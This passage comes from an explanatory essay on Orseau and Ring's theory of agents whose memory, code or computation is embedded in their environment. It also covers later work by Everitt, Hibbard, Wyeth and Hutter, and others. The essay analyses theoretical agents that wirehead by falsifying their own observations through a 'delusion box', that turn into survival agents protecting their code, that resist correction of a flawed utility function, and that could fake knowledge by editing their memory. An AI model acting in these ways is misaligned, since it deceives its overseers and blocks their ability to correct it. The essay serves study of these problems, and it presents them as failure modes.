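The static environment needs a long program to store a random string, but it still contributes far more than the copycat. It also contributes the most to the string of ones, because K(1000) is small. With Hutter's discount, the static and print-ones environments contribute about equally to the string of ones. The discount also raises the copycat's contribution to the random string to c × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻ᴷ⁽¹⁰⁰⁰⁾, much closer to the static environment's.

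The static environment's advantage extends to ordinary memories. Suppose an honest environment has recorded 1,000 steps. With weights of 2⁻ᵗ, its contribution is its prior times 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, because each step halves it once for the time passed and once for the action taken. A static environment containing the same memory avoids both reductions. Its program can store the honest environment's program and the list of 1,000 actions, and reconstruct the memory from them, which takes little more than 1,000 extra bits. The agent would therefore consider it vastly more probable that its memory had always been there than that the remembered events had happened. This belief alone would not change its actions, since all actions have the same result in a static environment.

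Hutter's discount removes most of the penalty for time but leaves the penalty for actions, which is least reasonable when the agent behaves predictably. An agent that always takes action 1 is certain to fill a copycat's memory with ones, but the formula gives this a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, as if the agent had tossed a coin at every step.

Wyeth and Hutter discuss Self-AIXI, a later universal agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and describe a prior that gives more weight to simpler policies. If Orseau and Ring's formula weighted action sequences this way, a long run of 1s would be more probable, and the copycat would be a plausible explanation for a memory full of 1s. The honest environment's weight would also come within a constant factor of the static one's if the agent had followed a simple policy and used Hutter's discount.

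Orseau and Ring note that their formula could omit the time discount if it counted only the first time each environment produced the memory, but they doubt that this would give the memory's true probability. They conclude that there may be "no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities".

Philosophers disagree about a similar choice in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? "Thirders" count each waking and answer 1/3, much as Orseau and Ring's formula counts each appearance of a memory. "Halvers" answer 1/2, as counting only the first appearance would give.

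Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues pair each view with a different way of making decisions. An agent that reasons like a thirder should reconsider only its present action and treat the rest of its policy as fixed. An agent that follows a version of the halver view should assume that any change it makes now will apply every time it is in the same situation. Neither method gives an agent reason to depart from the policy that is best in advance, so the probability it should assign to its memory being true depends partly on how it will use that probability in its decisions.

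## How does the memory paper fit with their work on altered code and embedded agents?

The memory paper is one of four in which Orseau and Ring moved parts of an ideal agent into the world it acts in. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) let the agent rewrite its own code and let the environment read it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) let the agent change its inputs, and then let the environment change the code. The memory paper exposed the agent's memory to the environment, but not its code. Its 2012 companion, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, exposed the code, the memory and finally the computation.

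| Paper | What the environment can do to the agent | What the agent can change | What runs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-modification and mortality* (2011) | Read its code | Its code | An outside computer |
| *Delusion, Survival* (2011), first part | Only send observations | Its inputs | An outside computer |
| *Delusion, Survival* (2011), second part | Read and rewrite its code | Its inputs and code | An outside computer |
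| *Memory Issues* (2012) | Read and rewrite its memory | Nothing directly | An outside computer |
| *Space-Time* (2012), space-embedded agent | Read and rewrite its code and memory | Its code and memory, if the environment allows | An outside computer |
| *Space-Time* (2012), space-time-embedded agent | Read, rewrite and compute all of it | Potentially its hardware too | The environment |

The 2012 companion paper describes the code in the first 2011 paper as modifiable by the environment, but the abstract of that 2011 paper gives the environment read-only access to the code.

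Even an environment that can only read the agent's code can cause problems, because it can reward the agent for changing that code. Orseau and Ring tested their agents with an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a version in which the agent can get more reward than it could any other way, but only by modifying itself so that it can take only a default action from then on. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it. Orseau and Ring call such agents mortal, because they can lose the ability to pursue their utility.

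### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The box applies a function to the environment's real output, and the agent sees the result. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The initial program leaves the output unchanged. Ring and Orseau meant the box to represent shortcuts that designers did not intend, such as an agent reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

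The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes that a world without a box would give the full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P passes 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, it starts by the time it is two-thirds sure that it has a box.

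The 2011 papers also include a goal-seeking agent, which gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal without the box, but three false observations would make the goal appear reached. Success through the box is then worth 2⁻³ instead of 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box whenever P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

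The prediction-seeking agent makes the box output something easy to predict, such as endless zeros. This blinds it, just as false observations blind the goal-seeking agent. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to falsify its reward, so it can still observe everything else.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box. It chose the box's program, so the box's output cannot rule out any environment that contains such a box. To learn which of those environments it is in, the agent must observe the environment's real output. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau explained that an agent cannot give itself new knowledge, because it already knows what it would be giving itself. Ring and Orseau's argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way.

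Orseau and Ring also found the knowledge-seeking agent the hardest to fool with false memories. Both results come from its utility function, which gives it no reason to write its own observations or settle into a predictable routine.

However, Orseau's explanation assumes that the agent remembers what it put into the box. If the agent could also edit its memory, it could fill its record with a long random string of observations and erase all trace of having done so. Very few environments would be consistent with that record, so a utility calculated from it would be close to the maximum, even though the agent had learned nothing. This cannot happen in the delusion paper, where the history is safe from such editing. The memory paper does allow the history to be altered, but its knowledge-seeking agent does not know this, so the question of whether it would fake its own knowledge does not arise.

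### Survival and self-modification

In the second part of the delusion paper, the agent's code is in the environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs it. At each step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment determines what that code will be. Ring and Orseau compare their agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is the original and 0 otherwise.

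Orseau and Ring argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like the survival agent. In their simplified case, the only possible alteration turns the agent into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent uses the box to get a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, and the reward is 0 if the code changes. Its reward is 1 exactly when the survival agent's utility is 1, so the two agents make the same choices. The designers' task no longer affects what the agent does, and it observes the outside world only to find and avoid threats to its code.

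The argument again covers agents that already know their environment. A survival agent that has to learn may stop exploring too soon. For example, an environment might delete the agent's code for one step each time the agent takes action 0, then restore it. The agent eventually stops taking action 0 for good, so it would not find out if the action became harmless. Ring and Orseau borrow this proof from Orseau's earlier work on AIXI. The memory paper uses the same work to argue that a reinforcement-learning agent becomes predictable enough to fool. The same forgeries could presumably fool a survival agent.

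The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to observe the real world to survive, but using the box blinds them to it. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it needs its intelligence to keep learning. But it places no value on survival alone, so it does not become a survival agent.

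Everitt, Filan and colleagues later worked out when the ability to self-modify is harmless (*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, 2016). The agent must predict how a modification would change its future behaviour, and it must judge that future by its present utility function.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the condition with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that would set its utility to 1 whatever happens. A "hedonistic" agent uses the command because it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent predicts its future as if its policy could not change, so it is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent meets both parts of the condition. It foresees that using the command would make it play worse chess, which is a loss by its present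 utility function, so it leaves the command alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy makes no modifications.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its observations do not depend on the modifications it makes. The second assumption rules out the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment rewards the agent for changing its code. Everitt and colleagues also exclude changes to the agent's inputs and changes that someone else makes to the agent, and refer readers to Orseau and Ring for the latter. They do not consider a falsified history.

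A realistic agent can also be hard to correct, because it resists changes to a badly chosen utility function. It may remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility. Removing that rule would also make it easier to give the agent a convincing false past.

### Agents computed by their world

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* builds on two earlier definitions of a good agent. Shane Legg measured an agent's intelligence by its rewards across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI scores highest on this measure, but Orseau and Ring point out that a real agent built to the definition would compute forever and never act. Under Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", the best agent is the best program that a particular machine can run. The program has a fixed amount of computing time per step, and the machine takes a default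 action if the program hasn't chosen one in time. Orseau and Ring combined the two definitions and then moved the agent into the environment in two stages.

The first stage describes a space-embedded agent, whose code and memory are stored in the environment. The agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines the policy the agent will actually have. The environment's output becomes the whole agent, whereas in the memory paper it becomes the agent's whole memory. Actions and observations no longer need a separate channel because the environment can read and write them in the agent's storage. An outside computer still calculates the agent's choices instantly.

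Once the environment contains the code, no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, some environment gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1. An ordinary environment could not do this, because it receives only actions and must treat agents that act alike the same way. The environment in the memory paper's third theorem leaves every deterministic agent without reward, but it does so because of how they behave. An embedded agent can be punished simply for being the program it is, so the best agent can only be the one that does best on average over the environments that seem likely.

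In the second stage the environment also does the computing, which makes the agent space-time-embedded. The agent gets as much computing power as its world provides, so the definition needs no separate time limit. Write πₜ for the state of the agent at step t, including its code and memory. The value of a sequence of states is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

where the sum runs over every state that could come next. As in the standard formula, each term adds the weighted utility of the sequence so far to the value of everything that may follow. Here, though, the average is over the agent's own possible next states, and ρ is the probability that the world would produce each one. The optimal agent is the initial program, π₁, with the highest value.

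Orseau and Ring limit the length of the initial program, because otherwise the best one might be infinitely long. The limit stands for the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. After the first step the agent can grow as far as its world allows.

Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square block of cells, and the cells around it can be in any state. If the programmers have 10,000 bits, they can set a block of 100 by 100. The block contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart, and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial block is the one whose heart should last longest. With enough cells, that block might have to detect gliders and avoid them.

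This is another survival agent, but the utility function need not appear anywhere inside it. The designers apply it as a standard from outside. The agent's boundary can also blur once the cells begin to interact, and the heart may drift away from the original square.

The formula has no maximum over actions, because nothing outside the world's own computation makes a choice after the start. Orseau and Ring say that only whoever writes the initial program exercises genuine choice. The framework avoids the memory paper's regress, in which an agent has to work out its past and its future from each other, because the designers rank the possible initial programs before any of them has a past to infer. If checking its memory or choosing at random would help an agent in the worlds the designers consider likely, programs that do so will rank higher.

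The memory paper takes the same approach in its first definition of a modification-aware agent, which compares whole policies in advance. Both definitions identify the best agent without describing how it reasons. An agent already running in such a world might still want to know which environments could have produced its present state. Orseau and Ring acknowledge this question. For the probability of a memory state, they refer to the memory paper, where they found no canonical answer.

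### Is the framework too general to be useful?

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard calls the framework elegant and says it can express any way of embedding an agent in its environment. But he objects that it provides no way to calculate ρ, the probability that the world will produce a given state. AIXI gets its probabilities from recorded observations, but this framework assumes nothing about observations, so Hibbard concludes that it cannot be the basis of a solution. Orseau and Ring had admitted that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

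Orseau and Ring suggest that ρ could be a universal prior adjusted for what people know about the world, or an accurate model of the real world. That is enough for a definition, but Hibbard wanted a design that someone could compute, and a universal prior doesn't help with that.

Hibbard's own alternative is a self-modeling agent, which learns from its history how much value its past actions led to and uses this to predict the value of its next action. It can therefore learn the benefit of extra computing power without simulating how it would use that power. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength can be estimated from how many moves ahead they search. The agent also needs a private source of random numbers so that a more powerful opponent cannot predict its actions. But because it learns from its recorded history, it would need something like Hibbard's secure memory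 to keep a false record from misleading it.

Wyeth and Hutter note that in the most extreme version of the framework, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the world. They accept that this seems to capture all the problems of embedding, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

Orseau had replied to similar worries in a 2013 interview with MIRI, including the fear that the framework lost the essence of an agent, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. He answered that the ordinary framework also allows for stones, which ignore their inputs and always output the same thing. He added that a future AI might copy itself and spread across many machines, making it hard to identify as a single entity. He and Ring had wanted a framework closer to reality, whether or not it made theorems easy to prove,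 and he blamed any difficulty in working with it on the real world rather than the framework.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that the framework is difficult, but a weaker one to Wyeth and Hutter, who doubt that we can learn enough about intelligence from it. In the memory paper, Orseau and Ring changed one assumption and kept the rest of the standard model, which let them prove theorems about what agents can detect and how they should act. The space-time paper changed nearly everything and consists mostly of definitions.

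### What later researchers built

*Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a model similar to Orseau and Ring's to study agents that reason about their own successors. These agents accept a self-modification only if they can prove that it is, in a certain sense, safe. They resemble Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will be beneficial. An agent whose method of reasoning about its successors is too powerful may become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, while one whose method is too weak cannot approve even obviously good ones. The paper covers altered code but not altered memory.

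Orseau's own next model, published in 2014, concerned agents that can be copied. The environment has several slots that can each hold an agent, and it can copy an agent and its memory from one slot to another. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* considers whether an agent should agree to be copied, including when the environment will delete one of the copies afterwards. The answer depends on which copies' futures the agent's value function counts as its own. The agent's future is uncertain, but the model assumes that the memory each copy inherits is true.

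In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor kept closer to AIXI with reflective AIXI, which removes the mismatch between an uncomputable agent and the computable worlds it considers. It adds a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. The agent can then consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate such an agent more and more closely. They see the agent's unlimited computing power as the main limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

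Wyeth and Hutter also analysed a simpler version, joint AIXI, which uses one universal prior to predict its actions and observations together. They proved that it can fail to learn even an environment with two possible actions and a constant reward. This failure requires a specially chosen, uncomputable sequence of actions, which the agent might never take. With a standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1, joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment. Reflective AIXI and joint AIXI both treat the agent's reasoning or actions more like the rest of the world, but they still predict from a history they assume to be correct.

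*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) returns to an idea close to space-time embedding. It treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, and describes the agent's abilities in terms of its inputs and outputs. It addresses how much an agent can do inside a larger world, not whether the agent's records are true.

The most extensive of these later theories is in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025). Their agent considers possible universes that include itself, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its actions are therefore evidence about what similar agents will do, and it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself where betrayal would be the rational choice under standard game theory. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how such an agent could safely modify its own algorithm or goals, and cite Orseau and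 Ring on that problem. They do not discuss altered memory. Their agent learns from its entire life history, which they describe as "a single, unbroken sequence of interactions".
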